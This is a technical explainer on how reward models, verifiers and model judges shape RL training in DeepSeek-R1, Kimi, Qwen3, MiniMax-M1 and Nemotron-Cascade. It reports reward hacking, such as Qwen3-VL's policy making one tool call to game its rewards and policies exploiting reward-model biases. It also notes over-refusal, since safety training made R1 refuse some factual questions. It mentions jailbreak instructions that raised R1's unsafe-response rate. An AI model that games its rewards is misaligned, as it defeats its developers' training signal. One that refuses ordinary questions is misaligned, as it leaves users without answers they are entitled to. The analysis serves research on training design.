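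Random ordering reduces position bias but doesn't fully remove it. If each of the four orders is an independent coin flip, all four will be the same for one pair in eight. For those pairs, a preference for the first response would look like a consistent verdict. DeepSeek could have avoided this by using each order twice.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, where a model has to identify the better of two responses. V3 scored 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six, slightly above the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet score of 88.7%. On the harder chat comparisons, it scored 79.8% with one verdict and 82.6% with six. R1's labels came from four verdicts and left out close calls, so they may be more accurate than these scores. But RewardBench has different prompts, and DeepSeek doesn't report how often people agreed with V3 on the 66,000 pairs.

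Removing close calls meant that the reward model learned only from clear differences between responses. This is a drawback in RL, where it has to rank 16 responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, many of which are likely to be similar. GRPO then magnifies small differences in their rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the whole dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer longer ones. In RL, the reward model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to reward answers that were useful to the reader while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward still affects the reasoning indirectly, because GRPO makes every token in a high-scoring response more likely, including the reasoning tokens that the reward model didn't score.

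The reward model has the same design as R1 apart from its scoring layer. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the pairs, limiting each example to 8,192 tokens, but set no such limit when the model scored responses in RL. The difference probably mattered little for helpfulness, since R1's summaries averaged 689 tokens on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

Arena-Hard is not fully independent of R1's training. According to the supplement, V3 labelled the training pairs using the same instructions that GPT-4 Turbo uses to judge the benchmark, so both models apply the same definition of a good response. R1's evaluation also gave GPT-4 Turbo only the final summary, the same part that the reward model had scored. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore good evidence that R1 learned to satisfy those instructions, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its answers.

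### The safety reward model scores the whole response

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under preset guidelines. The model scored each response on its own instead of comparing two, which suits the task because the safer of two responses may still be unsafe.

In RL, the safety reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. R1 shows its reasoning to users, so a harmless summary could follow a detailed explanation of how to do something harmful. Scoring the whole response addresses that risk, but it also lets the safety reward directly discourage certain kinds of reasoning, which DeepSeek had tried to avoid with the helpfulness reward.

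The safety reward had at least one side effect. DeepSeek reported that R1 did worse than V3 on a set of short factual questions in Chinese mainly because safety training had made R1 refuse some of them.

Even after its safety training, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the questions in one of DeepSeek's own tests, compared with 17.6% for V3. A language model graded the answers. When DeepSeek added instructions designed to get around the model's safeguards, R1's rate rose to 85.9%. DeepSeek's official service adds a separate check, in which V3 reviews conversations that contain certain keywords and can withdraw a response. With this check, R1's rate fell to 8.5% on the original questions and 4.3% with the added instructions. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without such a check gets the higher rates. The test doesn't include R1 before its safety training, so we can't tell from it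 how much the reward model helped.

### What the last 400 steps added

The second RL round used the following reward:

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning = R_rule

R_general = R_reward model + R_format

The type of prompt determines which rewards a response receives. A response to a maths problem receives the verifier's reward and the language score, and no reward model scores it. A response to a story request receives the helpfulness model's score, the format reward and the language score. For a safety prompt, the safety model's score replaces the helpfulness model's, and the other two rewards stay the same.

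GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so DeepSeek didn't have to put a verifier's 0 or 1 on the same scale as a helpfulness score. Scale does matter within a general prompt, where responses get both a helpfulness score and a language score. The language score is between 0 and 1, while a reward model's output has no natural limits. The language score will hardly affect which response scores highest overall if helpfulness scores in the group differ by several points, but it may determine this if they differ by a few hundredths.

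DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, from 1 to 0.7, because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage. The drawback is that less varied responses give the reward model smaller differences to rank them by.

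Few of the general prompts can have played any part in this. In the first RL round, each step used 32 questions. If the second round did the same, 400 steps had room for at most

400 × 32 = 12,800 questions

which is about a fifth of the 66,000 helpfulness prompts, even with no safety prompts and no maths or code in the mix. If DeepSeek drew prompts in proportion to the size of each set, the number of general questions would have been closer to 6,000.

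These figures are an inference, because DeepSeek says only that the second round kept most of the first round's settings, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact batch size. To use every helpfulness prompt once in 400 steps, DeepSeek would have needed 165 per step, about five times the first round's entire batch.

Preference rewards therefore played a much smaller part in R1's RL than the list of prompts suggests. Nearly half of the prompts were general, but most of those probably never produced a reward. With 16 responses to each question, the reward models could still have scored up to 204,800 responses in the last 400 steps, which is enough to change a model's style. But because R1 used them so briefly, it is weak evidence about the effects of training a policy with a reward model for thousands of steps.

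### Filter, labeller and reward

R1's training used model judgment in three ways, and a mistake would have had different consequences in each. When V3 filtered reasoning examples, it had a reference answer for comparison, and a wrong verdict added one bad example to a set of 800,000 or removed one good one. The policy wasn't learning from V3's verdicts as V3 made them, so it couldn't learn to exploit them.

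V3 labelled preference pairs without a reference answer. Occasional errors would partly cancel out across 66,000 pairs, but a consistent bias would not. If V3 regularly rated confident answers higher, for example, the helpfulness model would learn to score confidence highly. Querying V3 four times does not correct a bias that appears in all four judgments.

The two reward models then turned such labels into rewards, which the policy could adapt to. If the helpfulness model had inherited a bias from V3, the policy would move further towards that bias with each update in which it changed the relative rewards within a group of responses. DeepSeek limited this risk mainly by keeping the stage short. It didn't report having a reward model that it could safely use for a longer one.

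The revised DeepSeek-R1 paper acknowledges that reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that large-scale RL on those tasks remains an open problem. For R1, DeepSeek taught these tasks mostly through supervised examples and used reward models for only a few hundred steps.

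## Kimi k1.5 and Qwen3: judges that compare an answer with a reference

DeepSeek did not use reward models for maths because a policy can learn to exploit them. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 report, published in the same month as R1, describes a language model that grades maths answers during RL. This grader has a narrower job than DeepSeek's helpfulness model, because it is given the correct answer and only checks whether the response matches. Alibaba's Qwen3 report, published in May 2025, also describes a judge that compares responses with reference answers, used for general requests alongside a reward model that works without a reference.

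### Kimi k1.5's reward is 0 or 1

Moonshot fine-tuned its pretrained model on ordinary examples, then on a small set of long worked solutions, before starting RL. Du and colleagues write the reward as r(x, y, y*), where x is the question, y is the policy's final answer and y* is the known correct answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A program is correct if it passes the test cases. For answers that can take many forms, a trained model predicts whether y matches y*. The reasoning is not scored separately and is rewarded only when it leads to a correct answer.

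Kimi k1.5 uses a trained model to grade maths because a correct answer can be written in more than one form. In the paper's example, a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2) are equal, but if the answer key has the first and the response gives the second, a program that compares them character by character would reject the response.

The example is a good argument against string matching but a weaker one against programs in general, because algebra software, which Olmo 3's verifier uses, can multiply out the brackets and accept the answer. A model has a clearer advantage when answers mix words and symbols. "Every even number greater than 2" and "n = 2k for whole numbers k ≥ 2" describe the same set, but a developer would have to anticipate both forms to write a rule that matches them.

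### Moonshot's two graders

Moonshot trained two graders, both of which read the question, the reference answer and the response. The first outputs only a score, like a standard reward model, but Moonshot trained it on about 800,000 examples to judge correctness rather than human preference. The second is a Kimi model fine-tuned on a similar number of examples that included written reasoning, and it works through the comparison step by step before giving a verdict. Moonshot used the second grader in RL after manual spot checks found it 98.5% accurate, compared with 84.4% for the first.

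Reasoning probably helps here because the second grader can expand the brackets in (a + 2)(a − 2) before comparing it with the reference, while the first has to match the two without writing out any steps. The second grader uses more compute, though, because it writes out its reasoning for every response it scores.

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the answer key is wrong. Moonshot's sampling method could select problems with wrong keys more often. To focus training on weak areas, Moonshot sampled each problem in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the policy's success rate on it. A problem that the policy solves 90% of the time has a weight of 0.1. A problem with a wrong key that no response ever matches has a weight of 1, so it is sampled ten times as often.

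A mistake in the answer key would mostly waste computing time, because when every response to a problem scores 0, subtracting the mean leaves nothing to learn from. But if one response happens to make the same mistake, only that response gets a reward, and RL makes the mistake more likely.

### Removing questions that are easy to guess

A sound solution and a lucky guess earn the same reward if only the final answer is scored, so Moonshot left out multiple-choice and true/false questions. It also left out proofs, which usually have no short final answer to compare with a reference.

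Some other questions also have answers that are easy to guess, such as 0 or 1. To find them, Moonshot had a model answer each general question without any reasoning, and removed the question if the model got it right within eight tries. If each guess has a probability p of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance of removing the question is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that one guess is right | Chance that the filter removes the question |
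|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |

The filter therefore removes most questions that are very easy to guess but leaves many that a model would guess correctly only occasionally. Those do less damage because most of their rewards still come from actual solutions. Du and colleagues found that eight tries were enough to remove most of the easily guessed questions.

Unlike Moonshot, DeepSeek kept multiple-choice science questions for R1, despite the risk of rewarding guesses. Moonshot's exclusions apply whether a program or a model grades the answer, because both would accept a guess that matched the reference.

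### How Moonshot generated test cases

Many programming problems on the web come without test cases. Moonshot used a Kimi model to create them, starting from problems with known correct submissions. The model received the problem and instructions for CYaRon, a software library that generates test data. Moonshot then checked its output in three steps:

1. Produce 50 test cases for the problem.
2. Run ten correct submissions on each case, and keep the case if at least seven of them give the same result.
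3. Keep the problem if at least nine of the ten submissions pass all the remaining cases.

Moonshot reported what happened to a sample of 1,000 problems from online contests:

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Initial sample | 1,000 |
| Output can be checked without a special program | 614 |
| At least 40 valid test cases | 463 |
| Added to the training set | 323 |

The largest group of excluded problems needed a special checking program, usually because they had more than one correct output. If a problem asks for any shortest route through a maze, two correct submissions can print different routes, so agreement between submissions is not a useful test. The remaining problems therefore lean towards tasks with a single correct output.

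Agreement between correct submissions is good evidence that a test's expected output is right, but it doesn't show that the test will catch faulty programs. Fifty easy cases could pass every step and still give the full reward to a program that fails on unusual inputs. DeepSeek addressed this for R1 by also selecting tests that caught submissions known to be faulty, but Moonshot doesn't describe a step like this.

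In this method, a language model helps build the verifier but doesn't decide rewards during RL. Before training, the developer can find and delete a bad test the model wrote, whereas a judge makes new decisions throughout training.

### A reward for shorter answers

Kimi k1.5's responses grew much longer during RL. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy, but it costs more to generate, and Du and colleagues considered some of it overthinking. They added a reward based on each response's length relative to the shortest and longest responses to the same question:

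λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives λ. An incorrect response receives λ only if it is negative, and 0 otherwise. If all the responses have the same length, the length reward is 0 for all of them. For responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the rewards are:

| Length | λ | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
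| 3,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A wrong response therefore gets no bonus for being short but can still be penalized for being long. Moonshot multiplied the length reward by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness. With a weight of 1, the longest correct response would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than any wrong response could get.

When all three responses are wrong, the same weight gives totals of 0, 0 and −0.5, with a mean of about −0.17. Subtracting the mean gives about +0.17, +0.17 and −0.33, so the update makes the two shorter wrong answers more likely. Early in training, when more answers are wrong, this could train the policy to stop reasoning too soon. Moonshot found that the length reward could slow training at the start, so it left that reward out at first and added it later.

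The formula also exaggerates small differences in length. Responses of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens get the same length rewards as responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Moonshot avoids GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but dividing by the range of lengths has a similar effect on the length reward. As with R1's language score, the effect is strongest when every response is correct.

### Where Kimi k1.5's preferences came from

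The Kimi k1.5 report, including its appendices, describes no RL reward for helpfulness, style or safety.

Moonshot used human preferences during SFT instead. For writing and general questions, annotators ranked several responses from an early model and improved the best one, which became a training example. For maths and code, Moonshot used rejection sampling with rules and reward models, because it considered them more accurate and efficient than people at checking answers. Model judgments therefore influenced the starting policy as well as its later rewards.

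Moonshot also used DPO to train a version of the model that gives shorter answers. In each preference pair, the preferred response was the shortest correct one, and the rejected response was a longer one that was either wrong or at least 1.5 times as long. Choosing between them required only a correctness check and a token count, not a judgment of writing quality.

Kimi k1.5 thus relied on examples to teach general conversation and on RL to improve answers that have a reference.

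### Qwen3's four training stages

*Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of training after pretraining. The Qwen team applied all four to its two flagship models, which have 235 billion and 32 billion parameters. The first two stages build reasoning, and the last two add direct answers and general skills.

The first stage is a cold start on maths, code, logic and science problems, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first removed problems that were hard to verify, such as those with several sub-questions and requests for general writing. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. When it failed every time, human annotators checked the responses. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It kept this stage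 short, with few examples, to leave the policy room to improve in RL.

The second stage is reasoning RL on only 3,995 questions, each paired with a verifier, compared with 88,000 reasoning questions in R1's RL data. The Qwen team chose questions that the model hadn't seen in the cold start and that were as hard as possible while still learnable.

Training the 235-billion-parameter model on these questions took 170 steps. If each question were used only once, each step would have about 24 questions. The team says large batches helped, so the policy probably saw most questions many times. At 235 questions per step, for example, it would see each one ten times. With so few questions, the quality of each verifier matters more.

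The third stage returns to SFT and teaches the model to answer with or without written reasoning, depending on a flag in the prompt. The second-stage model wrote the reasoning examples, and the team selected among them by rejection sampling. The examples without reasoning cover a wider range of tasks, including creative writing, translation and role-play. The team assessed the quality of these examples with automatically generated checklists, a kind of rubric. General quality standards therefore affected Qwen3's training data before they appeared in its rewards.

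### Three rewards in the general stage

The fourth stage, General RL, covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The tasks include following instructions, keeping to a format, answering open-ended requests and using tools. In tool-use tasks, the policy takes several turns in a real software environment and receives the results of its actions. More specialized tasks include answering questions accurately from retrieved documents.

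The Qwen team used three kinds of reward and gave a reason for each:

| Reward | Grader | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program | Precise scoring that prevents reward hacking |
| Judge with a reference | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Handles varied tasks without a strict format, and avoids rejecting correct answers |
| Judgment without a reference | A reward model trained on human preferences | Covers more kinds of request, and improves engagement and helpfulness |

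The reason given for using rules is overstated. A rule can check something precisely and still miss what the user wanted, as Tülu 3's paragraph counter can. A well-designed rule limits what a policy can gain by cheating, but it doesn't make satisfying the rule the same as doing the task.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grades Qwen3, although it scored 18.9% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 85.7% for the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on. A reference can let a weaker model grade a stronger one because comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than finding the answer, at least when the two answers are easy to compare. This advantage shrinks if the judge has to follow a difficult argument to see that they agree.

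The reward model has no reference answer to compare with, so its training data matters more. The Qwen team says it trained the model on human preference data, whereas DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness model on V3's judgments. Using human labels avoids copying another model's preferences, but people have biases too and may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. The stated aim of improving engagement adds to this concern, since an engaging answer isn't always the most useful one.

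After this stage, scores rose on most general tests but fell slightly on hard maths and code. The Qwen team accepted this trade-off to make the model more versatile.

The Qwen3 report doesn't give the number of prompts or steps in General RL, the share of tasks that each reward covered, or the weights used when a response received more than one reward. As with R1's general prompts, it is therefore hard to tell how much each part of the training mattered. Qwen3's three rewards could have had equal influence, or one could have dominated.

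### Smaller Qwen3 models learn from larger ones

The Qwen team trained six smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation instead of the four stages. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". First, the student learns to imitate responses that teachers generated with and without reasoning. Then the student generates its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each possible next token closer to those of the teacher, which in this phase is one of the two flagship models.

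This gives the student much more information than RL does. For a 5,000-token response, a verifier gives one number, while a teacher gives a set of probabilities at each position. The student can therefore learn which tokens to change even when its final answer is wrong.

The Qwen team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, using only maths and code questions. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, after the model had imitated teachers' responses:

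| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Distillation on the student's own responses | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with about a tenth of the computing time. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left this share unchanged. This is strong evidence for distillation when a good teacher already exists. But the teacher was itself trained with RL, and the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without RL. The comparison also leaves out general requests, so it doesn't measure how well a student learns preferences that came from judges.

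Still, those preferences can reach the smaller models through the teacher. If training with the human-preference reward model made Qwen3 32B favour a certain tone, a student trained to match its probabilities will probably adopt that tone too. Ai2 used Qwen3 32B to write preferred responses for Olmo 3 Think and to grade its chat answers, so the rewards from Qwen3's General RL may have influenced Olmo 3 Think as well.

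### Matching an answer and resembling one

Kimi k1.5 and Qwen3 both give a judge a reference answer, but the reference has a different role in each. In Kimi k1.5, the judge checks maths answers, which are correct exactly when they are mathematically equivalent to the reference, so a capable enough judge could in principle make no mistakes. The policy can raise its reward by solving more problems or by finding wrong answers that the judge accepts, and a more capable judge accepts fewer of these.

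For general tasks, the reference may be only one of many good answers. Suppose a user asks for a way to reduce food waste at home, and the reference suggests planning meals. Freezing leftovers is also a good suggestion, but a judge that scores similarity to the reference could mark it down. If the judge scores usefulness instead, the reference does little to limit the judge's own biases. Even a judge that was better at comparing answers would still have to decide which differences matter.

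A judge's mistake also has different effects in the two systems. Moonshot's judge gives 0 or 1, so any error reverses the verdict. If eight responses to a hard problem are all wrong and the judge accepts one, that response has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = +0.875 while the other seven have −0.125. One bad verdict determines the whole update for that problem. With graded scores, a judge can make smaller errors, but it can make them on every response, for example by consistently scoring a certain style a little higher.

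Moonshot trained its judge to compare maths answers, while the Qwen team gave instructions to a general-purpose model. A trained judge can learn from examples of difficult comparisons, but it takes about 800,000 of them and may do worse on tasks outside its training. A developer can use a general model for a new task by writing new instructions. Outsiders can also study Qwen's judge more easily because they can download Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, although the Qwen3 report doesn't include the instructions.

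Moonshot says it used a judge in maths training for Kimi k1.5. The Qwen team describes judges only for General RL and says that rule-based rewards were widely used in reasoning RL. The team doesn't say how each of the 3,995 verifiers worked, so it may also have used a model to check some of those answers.

### What later Qwen reports disclose

*Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on RL with rubrics, cites the Qwen team's announcements of Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.6 in April 2026. Two reports from late 2025 describe rewards for models that work with images, video or sound, but newer models may use different rewards.

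*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that can also process and produce speech. The team trained the part that understands input and writes text with SFT, then distillation from a flagship Qwen3 model, then RL. Programs scored maths, code and checkable instructions. For tasks without a fixed measure of success, Qwen3 judged general responses and Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier vision model, judged those that depended on images. The judge received a reference answer "where applicable", so it presumably scored some responses without one.

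The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model for text, images and video, again separates reasoning RL from General RL. This time the team states that rules or code execution can verify every reasoning-stage task. It collected about 30,000 questions, discarding those that an early version of the largest model failed in all 16 attempts. Before training each model, it removed questions that the model already answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

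The reasoning stage has no format reward because the team found format instructions in the prompts sufficient. The team did penalize answers in a different language from the prompt, whereas DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in the target language.

In General RL, programs score tasks with clear answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3 compares other responses with a reference on several aspects of quality. The team's reasons are similar to those for Qwen3. Rules are precise, and model judges can accept correct answers in unexpected wording. The team also used this stage to correct specific faults. Models sometimes answer from expectation instead of from the image, so the team added checkable tasks that expose this, such as reading complex clock faces and counting objects when the number is surprising. Repetition and language mixing are too rare in ordinary training for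 RL to correct efficiently, so the team collected prompts known to cause them and penalized the policy when either fault occurred.

Neither report mentions a reward model trained on human preferences, although Qwen3-VL's General RL also aims to improve helpfulness and style on subjective requests. The team may have replaced that reward model with prompted judges, or may have used it without describing it. Either way, it could still have some influence, because Qwen3-Omni learned from Qwen3 teachers and Qwen3-VL was built on Qwen3 models.

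Qwen3-VL also had a separate round of training in using tools to examine images, which relied more on judges. Qwen3 32B judged whether the final answer was correct, and a second model judged whether the policy had interpreted the tools' results properly and reasoned coherently. In early experiments, the policy tended to make a single tool call no matter how difficult the task was, which was enough to score well on both rewards. The Qwen Team describes this as reward hacking.

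To discourage it, the team added a reward that compares the number of tool calls with a target set in advance. A program can count the calls, but the target depends on a model's estimate of the task's difficulty, and a policy could reach it by making unnecessary calls. The other two rewards don't rule this out, because an unnecessary call need not make the answer wrong or the reasoning incoherent.

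## Mixing rewards in one training run or in separate runs

The Qwen team trained Qwen3 on reasoning first and on general requests in a later stage, and DeepSeek used preference rewards for R1 only in the last 400 steps. Since then, MiniMax, Moonshot and, for a time, DeepSeek have combined maths, code and general requests in one long RL run, choosing the grader by the type of prompt. NVIDIA, Xiaomi and, later, DeepSeek trained on each type separately, either in successive stages or in specialist models that they then merged. Both groups say they want to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while learning another.

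### MiniMax-M1 adds general tasks to a run already under way

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, lists five kinds of RL prompt:

| Prompts | Number | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Nearly 50,000 | Program that checks the final answer |
| Logic puzzles | About 53,000 | A program for each of 41 kinds of puzzle |
| Competition programming | 30,000 | Test cases |
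| Software engineering | Several thousand | Test cases |
| General tasks | 25,000 | Judge, sometimes with a program |

Programs grade the answers to about 85% of the prompts. MiniMax began RL with only those prompts, then gradually mixed in the general tasks, adjusting the balance during training. It wanted the policy to keep improving at maths and code while it learned everything else. Because maths problems stay in the run until the end, an update that makes the policy worse at maths soon lowers its reward, and later updates can correct the decline.

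Some of the general questions, many of them scientific, have a correct answer that a model can word in many ways. For these, the judge grades how well the response matches the known answer on a five-level scale. Open-ended requests such as creative writing have no correct answer, so MiniMax gives the judge another model's answer for comparison. The policy's response scores 1 if the judge rates it better, 0 if the two are similar and −1 if it is worse.

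MiniMax picked these comparison answers by running a tournament among candidates from its own and outside models. The choice matters because, as in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all its poems beat the comparison poem and score 1. As the policy improves, a comparison answer that was useful early in training may become too easy to beat. The scale also doesn't distinguish a slightly better poem from a much better one.

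Some requests, such as one for a poem of exactly 14 lines, combine a checkable constraint with open-ended content. A program checks the constraint and the judge scores the quality. Tülu 3's RL stage rewarded only the constraint.

To train its judge, MiniMax looked for verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. DeepSeek had only randomized the order of the answers when it labelled pairs for R1. MiniMax's judge still tended to prefer long answers, and *MiniMax-M1* describes monitoring for this bias throughout RL.

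### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with RL only on questions with a reference answer. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a successor that Moonshot also trained with RL on open-ended requests. K2 answers without long written reasoning, so it isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense, but Moonshot reused K2's reward design in later models.

Moonshot calls one part of the training a "verifiable rewards gym". It covers maths, science, logic and code, where K2's answers face known solutions or unit tests. It also includes several tasks that a model grades:

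- **Instructions:** A program checks requirements such as length, and a judge handles those that take some understanding. A further check looks for responses that claim to have followed an instruction without doing so.
- **Faithfulness:** A trained judge reads each sentence for factual claims that the supplied material doesn't support.
- **Safety:** A judge applies a rubric to decide whether an adversarial prompt got past K2's safeguards.

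For tasks outside the gym, K2 grades its own responses. The announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website gives the example of writing a research report. K2 writes several responses to a request, then acts as critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics set out the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. K2 can weigh the rubrics against its own priors about what is good, so an outsider couldn't work out the reward from the rubrics alone.

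K2's self-critique avoids the separate retraining that DeepSeek objected to in reward models, because the critic changes along with the policy. But the critic may miss the policy's errors if both have the same blind spots.

Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a critic through SFT on preference data. As a safeguard, it keeps training the critic during RL on K2's latest answers to verifiable prompts, where a check has already established which answer is right. *Kimi K2* presents this as a way to ground subjective judgments in objective ones.

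How far that works depends on what the two kinds of judgment have in common. Practice at spotting false steps in proofs should help a critic spot false claims in a research report, but it is less clear how it would help the critic recognize a cliché in a poem. A critic's judgments of writing could drift while it stayed accurate on maths, and verifiable tasks wouldn't reveal the change.

To prevent forgetting, Moonshot both mixed tasks during RL and trained K2 to keep imitating a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples. Moonshot added the imitation training partly to keep K2 from over-fitting to the tasks in the mix.

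*Kimi K2.5* (2026) scores the same response with both fixed rules and model judges. The rules reward correct results on reasoning tasks and on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The judges add finer scores for qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the look of whatever the model has built. If every attempt at a coding task passes its tests, the judges' scores determine which attempt the update favours. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model can't adapt to just one.

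### DeepSeek-V3.2 trains specialists, then mixes

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a recipe with elements of both designs. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for maths, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, and also covered writing and general questions. Every specialist started from the same base model and was trained with large-scale RL. The specialists then generated the training examples for the final model. DeepSeek found that a model trained on those examples performed almost as well as the specialists, and that further RL closed the remaining gap.

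That further RL was a single stage of thousands of steps that combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests from the start. On reasoning and agent tasks, the model received a rule-based reward for the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. On general tasks, a judge scored each response using a rubric specific to the prompt. For a poem about a lighthouse, for example, the judge could check whether the poem has the requested form and whether the lighthouse matters to it, which are narrower questions than which of two poems is better.

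DeepSeek kept R1's preference stage short to limit reward hacking, but used a judge throughout a much longer stage for V3.2. This judge works from a rubric and replaced a reward model that outputs a single score. DeepSeek also removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, so small differences between rubric scores no longer grow into large updates. Either change could have made the longer stage safer.

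DeepSeek says it uses a single stage because this balances performance across domains and avoids the forgetting that often comes with several stages in a row. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also contains some evidence for treating domains differently. The penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point worked best at different strengths in different domains, and maths sometimes did better without it. DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data only, with a weaker length penalty and an added reward method for mathematical proofs.

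### Nemotron-Cascade starts with the reward model

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's models one domain at a time. A mixed batch has to wait for its slowest grader, and checking a maths answer is orders of magnitude faster than running a program against its tests. Response lengths also differ between domains, and with separate stages the researchers could set the length limit and other settings to suit each one.

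The team put the preference stage first, whereas DeepSeek had put it last for R1. They found that this stage made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for useful reasoning in the later maths and code stages.

The scores came from a reward model based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained on 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of them from public datasets. Wang and colleagues generated the rest by reversing the roles of the strong and weak models in Olmo 3 Think's pairs. The rejected response came from the stronger model, which answered a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and the preferred response came from a weaker model, which answered the real prompt. These pairs trained the reward model to prefer a relevant answer to a polished but off-topic one.

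They removed maths and competition-programming prompts from this stage because they trusted a program more than the reward model to score those tasks. In an early run that kept the maths prompts, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. They took all the stage's prompts from the reward model's training data because unfamiliar prompts produced misleading scores and sometimes made training collapse.

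A fixed rule can override a reward model even within the reward model's own stage. If a response to an English prompt contained words in another language, the team set its reward to 10 points below the lowest score in the batch. Suppose this happens to one response in a group of eight, and the other seven all score about 10 points higher. The group's standard deviation is then about 3.3, and GRPO divides by it, so a one-point difference among the other seven counts for only 0.3. The policy learns to avoid mixing languages but learns much less from that group about which answer was most helpful.

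### Nemotron-Cascade 2 changes the order

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, moved the preference stage to the middle and added a stage that combines several earlier versions of the model:

| Stage | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General requests (reward model) | Checkable instructions (programs) |
| 2 | Instruction-following | Science questions, tool use and structured output |
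| 3 | Maths (program) | Distillation from three teachers |
| 4 | Competition programming (test cases) | General requests (judge) |
| 5 | Software engineering | Long documents (judge) |
| 6 | – | Competition programming (test cases) |
| 7 | – | Software engineering |

The new version also replaced the reward model with a judge. A large Qwen3 model reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each one and ranks them. It compares every pair among the 16 responses to a prompt, for a total of 120 comparisons. In the long-document stage, another large Qwen3 model judges answers to questions.

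Yang and colleagues put instruction-following first because it tended to lower general chat scores, while the later preference stage had almost no effect on instruction-following. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, by contrast, the preference stage cut IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points. That stage ran for about 800 steps with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, while the newer one ran for about 30 steps with a penalty. The new order may therefore not be the only reason for the difference, since a shorter stage with a penalty would be expected to lower IFEval scores less wherever it came in the sequence.

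The team's view of forgetting also changed. Wang and colleagues argued that RL is less prone to it because the policy generates its own training responses, and so keeps producing old behaviour that still earns rewards. They also argued that rewards in different domains overlap, since a clear and accurate answer is good almost everywhere. This argument is strongest for habits that several domains share, because a stage with no maths prompts gives the policy no practice in skills that only maths requires. Yang and colleagues report that a well-chosen training order reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it as the number of tasks grows, and that the best order depends on the model.

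In the second stage, they trained on science questions, tool use and structured output together because the tasks had similar lengths and checking times, and no benchmark got worse. When they added other domains to the long-document stage, performance on unrelated benchmarks fell. These results suggest that whether mixing works depends on the tasks.

### How distillation merges specialists

The new third stage uses on-policy distillation, the method behind the smaller Qwen3 models, in which a teacher scores each token of the student's own responses. With several teachers, the type of prompt determines which one does the scoring. For each token, the student receives an advantage of

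log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student assigns a word a probability of 0.10 and the teacher assigns it 0.30, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.10, and the word becomes more likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.02, the advantage is about −1.61. The advantage is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

Yang and colleagues took all three teachers from their own training process. The teacher for general requests had been through preference training. A second teacher came from the instruction-following and multi-domain stages. The maths teacher was the model after SFT and before any RL, because its maths was already strong and some RL stages had shortened the model's reasoning.

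Distillation was also quick, raising the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps. Preference training from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. As with Qwen3, this comparison leaves out the training the teacher needed.

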